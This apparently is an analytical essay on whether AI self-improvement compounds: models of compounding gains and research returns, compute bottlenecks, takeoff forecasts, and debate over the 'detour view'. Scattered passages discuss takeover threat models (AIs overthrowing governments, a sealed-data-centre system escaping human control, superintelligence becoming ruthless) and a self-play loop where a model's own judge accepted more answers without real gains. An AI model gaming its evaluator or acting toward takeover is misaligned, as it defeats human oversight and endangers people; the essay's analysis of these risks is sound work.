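Google's kernel shows how small g can be. The 1% saving lets Google train the next Gemini with about 1% more compute. Suppose, generously, that doubling Gemini's training compute would double the savings it finds. With 1% more compute, it would find a saving of 1.01% instead of 1%. The first saving has then added a hundredth of a percentage point to the second, so g is about 0.01 and the total is 1.01%. AlphaEvolve may well find another 1% next year and another the year after. Those savings would accumulate, but almost all of each would have been found without the one before.

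A g above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. With x = 1% and g = 1.1, ten rounds add up to a gain of about 16%, which takes five years if each round means spending six months training a new model. The length of a round matters as much as the gain, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models delay and rising difficulty as well as the gain.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the swap test, an experiment that shows whether an improving system has become better at improving. Researchers give an earlier and a later version of the system the same starting point and budget, then compare what each produces. To demonstrate compounding, they would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the difference grows.

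Few studies test whether a later improvement procedure works better than an earlier one. Of the 90 studies Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, and only 4 of those compared the earlier and later procedures from the same start at the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked two or more reruns of the whole loop, so many of the other results could come from one lucky run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also give examples of loops that only seemed to work. In one self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were for.

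Two of the tests of research agents, Anthropic's training code and TasteVal, come close to a swap test, because every model gets the same starting point. Later models do much better in both, which is good evidence that they are better improvers, at least of small training runs. But we can infer little about g from this, because help from earlier models is only one reason why later ones are better. To estimate g, we would need to know how much weaker Claude Opus 5.5 would be if earlier Claudes had not helped build it.

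In July 2026 the startup Weco presented AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. The result beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. The rewritten program does AI research itself, so it could in principle take over the rewriting. Weco claims only the first of three levels of self-improvement for it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that AI systems in general can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has shown that their improvement reliably accelerates.

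### Returns to research effort

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and others use a fuller model, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It asks what happens if AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Software efficiency, S, measures how much the company can do with its existing chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI. E is all the research effort spent so far. The parameter r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E, or in units that start both at 1,

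S = E^r

Good ideas become harder to find, so every doubling of S needs more effort than the last. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates without more chips. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. From these assumptions it follows that each doubling of S takes 2^((1 − r) ÷ r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

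| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days |

The formula for the total gain also gives the total time. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 0.82 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 33 months. No real process could double infinitely many times, because software has limits and r would fall as researchers approached them. An r above 1 therefore implies that progress speeds up for a while, but doesn't determine how far it goes.

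To estimate r, researchers take a field with records of both effort and results and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software. In computer vision, they compared the growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing needed to recognise images equally well, and got an r of about 1.4. For the chess program Stockfish, they got about 0.8. Forethought's later simulations of a software explosion use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2.

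At the low end of that range, 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress slows. At the high end, 3.6, each takes 0.6 times as long, so progress speeds up. Forethought had to adjust the measured values in both directions before applying them to AI research. Better algorithms can make the AIs doing the research more capable as well as more numerous, which raises r. But the human researchers in the historical data had more chips every year, and the model assumes no such growth, which lowers r. A basic weakness of the method is that if researchers, chips and efficiency all grow steadily together, we can't tell from the growth rates alone how much of the efficiency gain came from the researchers.

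### Whether chips hold research back

In the model, doubling the AI workforce doubles research effort, which is too optimistic if experiments also need chips. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour and a fixed amount of research compute, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, so r must be more than 1.8, and an r of 1.4 would no longer be enough.

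However, more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as S grows, the threshold would go back to 1. Efficiency helps less when an idea has to be tested in a training run as large as the newest model's. The real threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8, depending on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

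Erdil considers chips a tighter constraint than this. The rapid algorithmic progress of the past came while companies were also multiplying their computing power, so nobody has seen what a flood of researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. If ideas and experiments are useful only together, the extra researchers will mostly wait. How tight the constraint is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution from Kwa's calculation. Suppose that labour and chips start with equal weight and that the number of chips stays fixed. The most that an unlimited number of researchers could speed up algorithmic progress is then

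| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A modest disagreement about σ can therefore determine whether someone expects an intelligence explosion or a limited speedup. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers and chips could readily replace each other, but in a second version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so at all.

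TasteVal provides some evidence that better judgement can substitute for computing power, since a model that reaches an expert's result with less than half the computing needs fewer chips. But its experiments fit on a single chip, and the dispute is mostly about larger ones. Tadepalli's explanation of Anthropic's pace also allows for a feedback loop, but that loop depends on budgets and chip factories, so it can hardly finish within weeks.

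### Forecasts that rest on compounding

Cotra expects by default that researchers will get faster and faster as models improve, and thinks this naive extrapolation points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a laboratory's pace doubles each time it makes as much progress as used to take two years. The first such step takes two years, the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, then three months, and so on. However many steps follow the first, together they take less than two years.

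The result depends on the assumption that the same amount of progress always doubles the pace. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. That would still be extraordinary, but the time between doublings wouldn't get shorter and shorter, as it would in an explosion. One observed doubling is consistent with either pattern.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end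 of 2028 without a slowdown. By Mowshowitz's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

These forecasts are not independent, since all of them were made at least partly in response to METR's assessment of one company. Mowshowitz finds it odd that a few points on a graph changed people's views so much when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. The sums above are also a reason for caution about the dates. With a first gain of 1%, three rounds add up to 2.7% at g = 0.9 and 3.3% at g = 1.1, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. After twenty rounds, the totals are about 9% and 57%.

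Patel has a different argument for superintelligence by 2030, which doesn't require AI to be good at most jobs first. He grants that current models are worse than people at almost everything. But if they become very good at AI research, they could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be more capable in general.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who objects that the argument for recursive self-improvement overlooks the hard part. Before an AI can improve its score on a measure, someone has to find a measure it cannot satisfy by cheating and build the data and training environments to go with it. Patel replies that AI research has many such measures. In pretraining, the loss on text the model has never seen can be checked automatically and is exactly what developers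 want to lower. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

Patel adds that learning algorithms tend to be useful far beyond the problem that first justified them. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, to improve translation, and it later proved good at generating images too. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han also compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. AI researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text is about, so AI that can do their job could do this too.

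This is a good answer to the claim that AI research as a whole can't be checked. It is less convincing about speed, because a result that is easy to check can still take a lot of compute to produce. Each attempt at the general relativity test, for example, would require pretraining a new model from scratch.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) gives some evidence of how well today's models do this work. It reports results on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, to which about 60 AI researchers contributed. The score is the share of the gap to the best possible result that an agent closes, as with Anthropic's alignment agents. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

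Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The pretraining figure is probably better than it looks. On some tasks, a loss of zero counts as the best possible result, but no model of human writing can reach it because people are not perfectly predictable. Cutting a loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would close only 6.7% of the gap to zero, although developers would be delighted with that improvement. A low score in one month also can't show whether the gains compound, which depends on how much each model's contribution improves the next.

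### Naam on difficulty and Salvaggio on the self

Ramez Naam, who wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, has doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion since at least 2014. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, Naam argued that designing an intelligence twice as smart may be much more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as smart as the whole team that built it could design one about 1.4 (√2) times as smart as the team. The new AI would be only about 70% as smart as the AI that designed it.

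The calculation is right, but it assumes that each AI starts from nothing. Real developers keep their predecessors' code, data and ideas, which is why Forethought's model counts all the effort so far. When researchers can build on earlier work, rising difficulty slows progress without reversing it. Whether it slows progress enough to stop the gains from compounding again depends on r. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the whole question resembles Drake's equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. The question in Naam's later title is still a good one. If an explosion had already started, the pace of progress should keep rising, and METR's comparison of two periods shows only one rise.

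In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" means. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) answers that the word has no philosophical meaning here and that "auto-improvement" would do equally well. But someone still has to decide where the self ends, and a wider boundary makes a loop easier to find but less remarkable. If the self is a model's weights, R1's training qualifies, though it depended on questions, rewards and chips from outside. If it is Gemini plus the engineers who set up AlphaEvolve, the loop is complete, but it includes people. If it is all of Anthropic, the company is improving itself as companies always have.

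Salvaggio also expects a loop without outside input to degenerate. The agents are copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. In an experiment from the summer of 2026, researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The models could build the technical set-up, but they didn't use feedback or give up on approaches that had clearly failed.

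This objection is stronger than the one about the word. Designers can partly counter convergence, as AlphaEvolve does by keeping separate populations of programs, but nobody has a comparable remedy for poor judgement about when to start again. If that judgement limits research, large gains on scored tasks will add little to the next model, and g will stay low. But the experiment tested only models from one summer, and TasteVal suggests that this judgement is improving.

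Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to the sceptics but finds no decisive argument on their side. The most general reason for doubt is that very large changes rarely happen very quickly. Williams counters this with the recent record of people who relied on it. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would score a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. In a debate on 27 November, for example, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

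## What the cases do to the detour view

Nobody has shown that the gains compound, so we cannot tell from the cases where a takeoff would begin. The cases are still relevant to the detour view, because at least one of its three claims does not depend on compounding.

### The three claims against the evidence

The claim that language models will not become dangerous agents has not been tested directly. People set the goals in all five cases, and the longest projects that agents ran alone lasted days. People at OpenAI still often have to step in, though people at Anthropic have had to do so steadily less often. Byrnes's forecast that language models will never build a large company on their own therefore still stands, but the trend is against it. Byrnes is less sure about the danger. When the podcaster Liron pressed him on it in February 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline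 takeoff*, Byrnes thought that language models could not wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, but on what a takeover would require he said, "Maybe I should just say I don't know."

The cases count more heavily against the claim that self-improvement will start in another kind of system. METR's assessment is good evidence against this claim if it means that language models will contribute little to the next generation. The claim could still be true if it means that they will never develop their successors without people, because people still choose the goals and make the most important contributions to training. But it now depends on the human share of the work, which has been shrinking.

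The cases support the remaining claim, that language models may speed up the search for a successor. Coding agents and faster kernels help with almost any kind of neural network. But so far they help with experiments more than with ideas, and the TasteVal submissions contained no component new to the literature.

### Kernels, code and compilers

Someone who holds the detour view can answer that all of this is tooling, like compilers or PyTorch. That answer fits Google's kernel well, because a slightly shorter training run hardly helps the next Gemini find more savings.

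The detour view fits the research agents less well. A compiler translates the program it is given and doesn't help decide what to write. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run, and chose more efficiently than the experts. People still picked the research tasks, so a defender of the view can call the agents tools with a wider job. But "tool" then covers much of what a junior researcher does, and calling something a tool no longer shows that it can't start a takeoff.

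Ruthenis (2025) recognises this possibility in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, which describes a "sleepwalking Singularity" where language models never become generally intelligent but still automate research on language models. Most of that research can be checked quickly, for example by seeing whether the loss fell or a benchmark score rose. If an agent gets stuck, a program can discard the attempt and start another, much as AlphaEvolve does. The resulting system might take hours to do familiar work that would take a person a thousand years, but still get simple subtractions such as 9.9 − 9.11 wrong.

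Ruthenis gave the more dramatic versions of this scenario a probability of about 5%, and thought even that was probably too high. But he could imagine such a system killing everyone, because defeating humanity may not require any new ideas. So language models might still produce a takeoff even if they are only tools.

### Models that no longer only imitate

Another reply is that reinforcement learning has turned language models into something other than imitators, so their successes do not count against a claim about imitation. This is partly right, since R1-Zero's reward never compared its reasoning with human text. But the detour view also holds that language models are not the direct ancestors of whatever system starts a takeoff. R1-Zero began as a model pretrained on text, and the same method did little for DeepSeek's smaller models. If a descendant of R1-Zero started a takeoff, a language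 model would be its direct ancestor.

Byrnes himself believes nearly the opposite, that models still get most of their ability from imitation even after reinforcement learning. He gave Liron two main reasons, but cautioned that he doesn't work at a laboratory and can't see the latest methods. The first is that reinforcement learning gives the model less information. In pretraining, the model learns exactly what should have come next at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may work for several minutes and learn only whether the result was right. Reinforcement learning can therefore change the weights much less than pretraining, even when developers use equal computing power for both.

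The other reason is that reinforcement learning adds little optimisation compared with pretraining. Byrnes cites research in which a model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning usually produces the trained model's answer within a thousand attempts. Picking one outcome in a thousand takes log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of optimisation. Pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random weights would practically never produce the answer.

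Byrnes's figure of 10 bits depends on the length of the problem. In the earlier ten-step example, training raised the success rate on each step from 50% to 95%, a gain of log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.93 bits, per step. That adds up to 9.3 bits over ten steps and 93 over a hundred. On a hundred-step problem, the untrained model would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts and the trained one about once in 170. No single step is new to the model, but research projects consist of many steps, most of them familiar, so reliability may matter more in research than on competition problems.

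A defender of the detour view can't combine Byrnes's position with the reply about reinforcement learning, because they disagree about what supplies most of the models' ability. If imitation still does, it has gone far enough to help double the pace of progress at Anthropic. If reinforcement learning supplies most of it, imitation was the first stage of the route.

### A successor that language models hasten

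People who hold the detour view can also accept the cases by saying that language models will bring the successor sooner without being part of it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that this offers little reassurance that human-level AI is far off. In his family tree of AI methods, today's chatbots descend from the transformer of 2017, which descends from modern deep learning. He dates modern deep learning to 2010. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Even critics of language models, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the field went wrong no earlier than the transformer.

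To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. In its usual form,

chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally large advance is therefore 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, within nine years, and 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the same calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within a little over five years. Someone who thinks AI needs another advance on that scale should still take the next few years seriously.

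These figures are rough because the rule uses only a method's age and doesn't account for how hard the next discovery is. Alexander expects the wait to be shorter because the field has many more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. The cases support shortening the estimate for the time spent running experiments, but they provide little evidence about how soon someone will have the right idea.

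Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. Laboratories will switch only when more computing power stops improving language models, and progress will then resume from that point at about the same rate. The switch should cause little delay, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the chips for that now exist.

Byrnes expects a break in the trend instead. The ready supply of chips makes his scenario more plausible too. He thinks the new algorithm could need only a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022. If so, a laboratory could run it from the first day on far more chips than it needs. Alexander's argument makes a long pause unlikely but does not rule out a jump.

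### Byrnes on learning after training

The fourth reply concerns what a model can learn after training, when its weights are fixed. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at one time, but it loses that information when the session ends unless a program saves it.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) contrasts this with what he calls "real" continual learning, in which an algorithm permanently changes its own weights as it acts and keeps improving. His examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, and an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games. Such learners can start from random settings, build new concepts on top of old ones, and discover things nobody around them has demonstrated.

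One might hope that a language model could pick up this ability by imitating people, who have it. Byrnes argues against this with a thought experiment:

1. The Atari program learns to play Breakout from scratch, changing its weights over a million rounds.
2. A transformer observes the whole process and learns to predict each move.
3. Its developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by its own predictions.

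The transformer may well imitate a beginner or an expert. But to keep improving as the Atari program did, it would have to reproduce millions of weight updates using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could search through every possible algorithm and find the Atari program's learning rule, but training a transformer searches only through what a transformer with fixed weights can do. The practical way to find out what a million steps of learning lead to is to run them, which is no longer imitation.

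By the same argument, a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

Commenters on Byrnes's post objected that a model can leave itself notes. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on it in the context window. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, which depends on simpler concepts in turn. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many unfamiliar concepts it can build on one another before it writes something. It starts the next token with the same weights, so its own notes are as unintelligible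 to it as the textbooks. A student who spends weeks on the textbooks, by contrast, changes as she reads, and her notes come to make sense to her.

One commenter answered that writing gets around the limit on layers, because the model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can in principle carry out a million steps in sequence. But each token passes little information back to the first layer, at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers. Byrnes doubts that any text would suffice, and nobody has run the experiment.

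The same commenter pointed out that AI research may not need new concepts as deep as linear algebra. The fields it relies on are already well developed, and models learned them in pretraining. This fits the cases, in which agents made progress by tuning and combining known methods. Even if Byrnes is right that language models can't found a new science, they might still improve one another within an existing one.

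The post makes a narrower claim than the detour view. Byrnes says in an aside that he believes language models can't reach superintelligence, but he warns readers not to take the post as proof of that. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes and questions the aside. The post also leaves open whether developers could add a procedure that keeps updating the weights.

Researchers at Anthropic have been more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks, and the company's Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues still treated it as an open question in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, and observed that the field largely frames it as managing context.

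Better context management may be enough for many purposes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that saved notes and summaries will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using them. In one of its examples, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always mentions it. These gains are in keeping track of information, which Byrnes distinguishes from building new knowledge.

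### The sealed data centre

Amodei often describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes takes the phrase literally and imagines sealing the geniuses in for a hundred years with only a virtual world to explore. If they were people, they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, as humanity has over its history. Byrnes told Liron that millions of language models could spend thousands of years in such a box without building up knowledge in this open-ended way.

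Byrnes used the same scenario to explain why he expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default. A century of new ideas would not fit in a context window, so the models would have to keep changing their weights. They would have no human examples to learn from in fields that people had not invented, so they would have to train on their own output and choose which of it to keep. If they kept the ideas that led to good results, they could improve, but this selection would gradually replace the habits they had learned from human text, including their friendliness. If they chose in some other way, he expects they would get "dumber and dumber".

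Byrnes's main forecast is that language models can't do this. If some do succeed, he expects them to become ruthless. So he could remain almost as worried even if the detour view is false, because the good behaviour of today's Claude would still be weak evidence of how its distant descendants would behave.

Some of the evidence supports his view. Models that train on their own unfiltered output get worse, and most of the systems that set their own exercises levelled off within a few rounds. But AI research is unusual because models sealed in a data centre would already have the chips needed for its experiments. They could still test ideas about machine learning without access to physics laboratories or markets. A training run produces results that were in nobody's data, and the measured loss does not depend on what the models believe.

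Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's argument that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people very little chance of controlling it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence. If Reed is right, AI systems improving themselves in a sealed loop could become extremely good at machine learning without surpassing people at everything else.

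Real companies also don't seal the box. They train a new model every few months, and the work of earlier models goes into it. Liron suggested that notes and a fresh training run every few days might make up for the missing ability. Byrnes answered that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments, especially for coding, so progress in coding is weaker evidence of progress in other abilities than it seems. This is a fair warning about the cases, which mostly involve code, mathematics and machine learning. But it is a better defence of the claim about dangerous agents than of the claim about self-improvement, because AI research consists largely of the work that companies have targeted.

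### What the view rules out

A view that allows language models to speed up almost anything is hard to refute unless its holders say what cannot happen. Ruthenis came closest to doing so, with four scenarios and rough odds:

| Scenario | Are language models generally intelligent? | Can they automate research on language models? | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Already awake" | Yes | Yes | 5% |
| "Impending awakening" | Not yet, but they will be, after a sudden change | Yes | 10% |
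| "Sleepwalking Singularity" | No, and they never will be | Yes | 5% |
| "Dead to the world" | No, and they never will be | No | 80% |

In the last scenario, language models never do any task both reliably and on their own, so people remain the slowest step. A closed loop would contradict this. But Ruthenis's 80% also includes loops that close and then produce disappointing results, which makes the forecast harder to refute. Faster progress alone doesn't count against it either, because Ruthenis expects that even these models may greatly speed up AI research, including research on other paradigms. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled therefore fits the scenario Ruthenis considered most likely.

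Ruthenis had also revised the earlier doubts about mathematics, and by autumn 2025 thought that language models could basically automate formal mathematics in any of the four scenarios. A model can draw on far more known theorems than a person can remember, so it may solve a hard problem without inventing a concept. This revision came before the major proofs of 2026, so it wasn't a response to them, but the view now rules out less. It still rules out inventions on the scale of probability theory or quantum mechanics. Ruthenis admits to having no precise definition of innovation, so people would probably disagree about whether a particular result qualified.

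Byrnes's predictions are easier to test. One concerns the linear algebra experiment. He also guessed, in conversation with Liron, that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would be. The linear algebra test would be more informative if the model passed. A small model's failure would mean little, because small models do poorly even on subjects in their training data, and removing every trace of linear algebra from a leading model's training data would be expensive. If a model of any size learned the subject from its context window and extended it, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

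### Where its holders stand

Byrnes has changed the wording of his forecast but kept its substance. He told Liron that he used to say language models would plateau and now thinks this was the wrong word, since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He expects that some abilities will always be beyond language models. When asked about agents that work for hours, he said he had never had a firm forecast but supposed they would have surprised him. He had not yet installed a coding agent, though he believed the reports about them.

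Ruthenis had avoided the word "plateau" from the start, in *A Bear Case*. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to human-level general intelligence. Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance to outcomes in which these models transform or destroy the world anyway, which matches the total for the first three scenarios in the table.

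These statements all predate METR's assessment of November 2026, so they can't show how either writer would respond to it. There is no sign that either has given up the view.

Yudkowsky and Soares never committed themselves to the detour view. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they and their co-writers say that recent progress in machine learning seems to have brought human-level AI within reach, and that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Yudkowsky opened an August 2026 debate with the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving by claiming that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). That claim doesn't depend on which kind of AI becomes superintelligent.

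The clearest change of mind is Patel's, although he never held the full detour view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he quoted Byrnes's reply to people who blame AI's limited economic effect on slow adoption: skilled immigrants find a place in the economy immediately, so AI with human abilities would too. Patel then expected such AI within a decade or two. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he no longer thinks they need those abilities to automate AI research. He accepts much of Byrnes's diagnosis but rejects the forecast that Byrnes bases on it.

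### A gradual loop and a sudden takeoff

Byrnes and Ruthenis predict where a takeoff will start and also that it will be sudden. Either prediction could fail without the other:

| Where it starts | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language models or their descendants | Both predictions wrong | Wrong about the start, right about the speed |
| Another kind of system | Right about the start, wrong about the speed | Both predictions right |

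The cases so far most resemble a gradual takeoff that starts with language models. Each round takes months and huge numbers of chips, and people set the goals and check much of the work. If AI became far superhuman this way over several years, both the detour view and the old picture of a program that rapidly rewrites itself would be false. *Lossy self-improvement* expects coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't treat it as certain that language models will then keep accelerating on their own.

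A loop that starts gradually might later speed up. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. Christiano, in his interview with Patel, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. If Kokotajlo and Christiano are right, the takeoff could be about as fast as Byrnes expects, but it would come from language models and a great deal of computing, without needing a simple algorithm that everyone had missed.

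Greenblatt doubts that a new paradigm would take off as suddenly as Byrnes expects. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt forecast a takeoff lasting six months to a few years, possibly a decade, and said this did not depend much on language models scaling all the way. One reason is that computing power will probably drive progress in the next paradigm too, so researchers will first reach each new ability at great expense. Another is that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. But on Byrnes's account, nobody would use the brain-like system while it worked badly, so the rest of the world would still see a sudden jump.

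Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before anyone else builds powerful AI. Greenblatt also counted the massive investment in AI as roughly 2-to-1 evidence for a slower takeoff, because the sudden scenario gives no reason to expect such investment. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's probability of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 33%, but only from 90% to 82% if they started out confident.

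Greenblatt thought a less extreme jump was more likely. In the comment, Greenblatt estimates about a 10% chance that a new paradigm or a burst of better algorithms suddenly delivers at least two years' worth of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that this happens before AI is vastly superhuman. More chips and more automated research make such a jump more plausible, and language models are helping to produce both.
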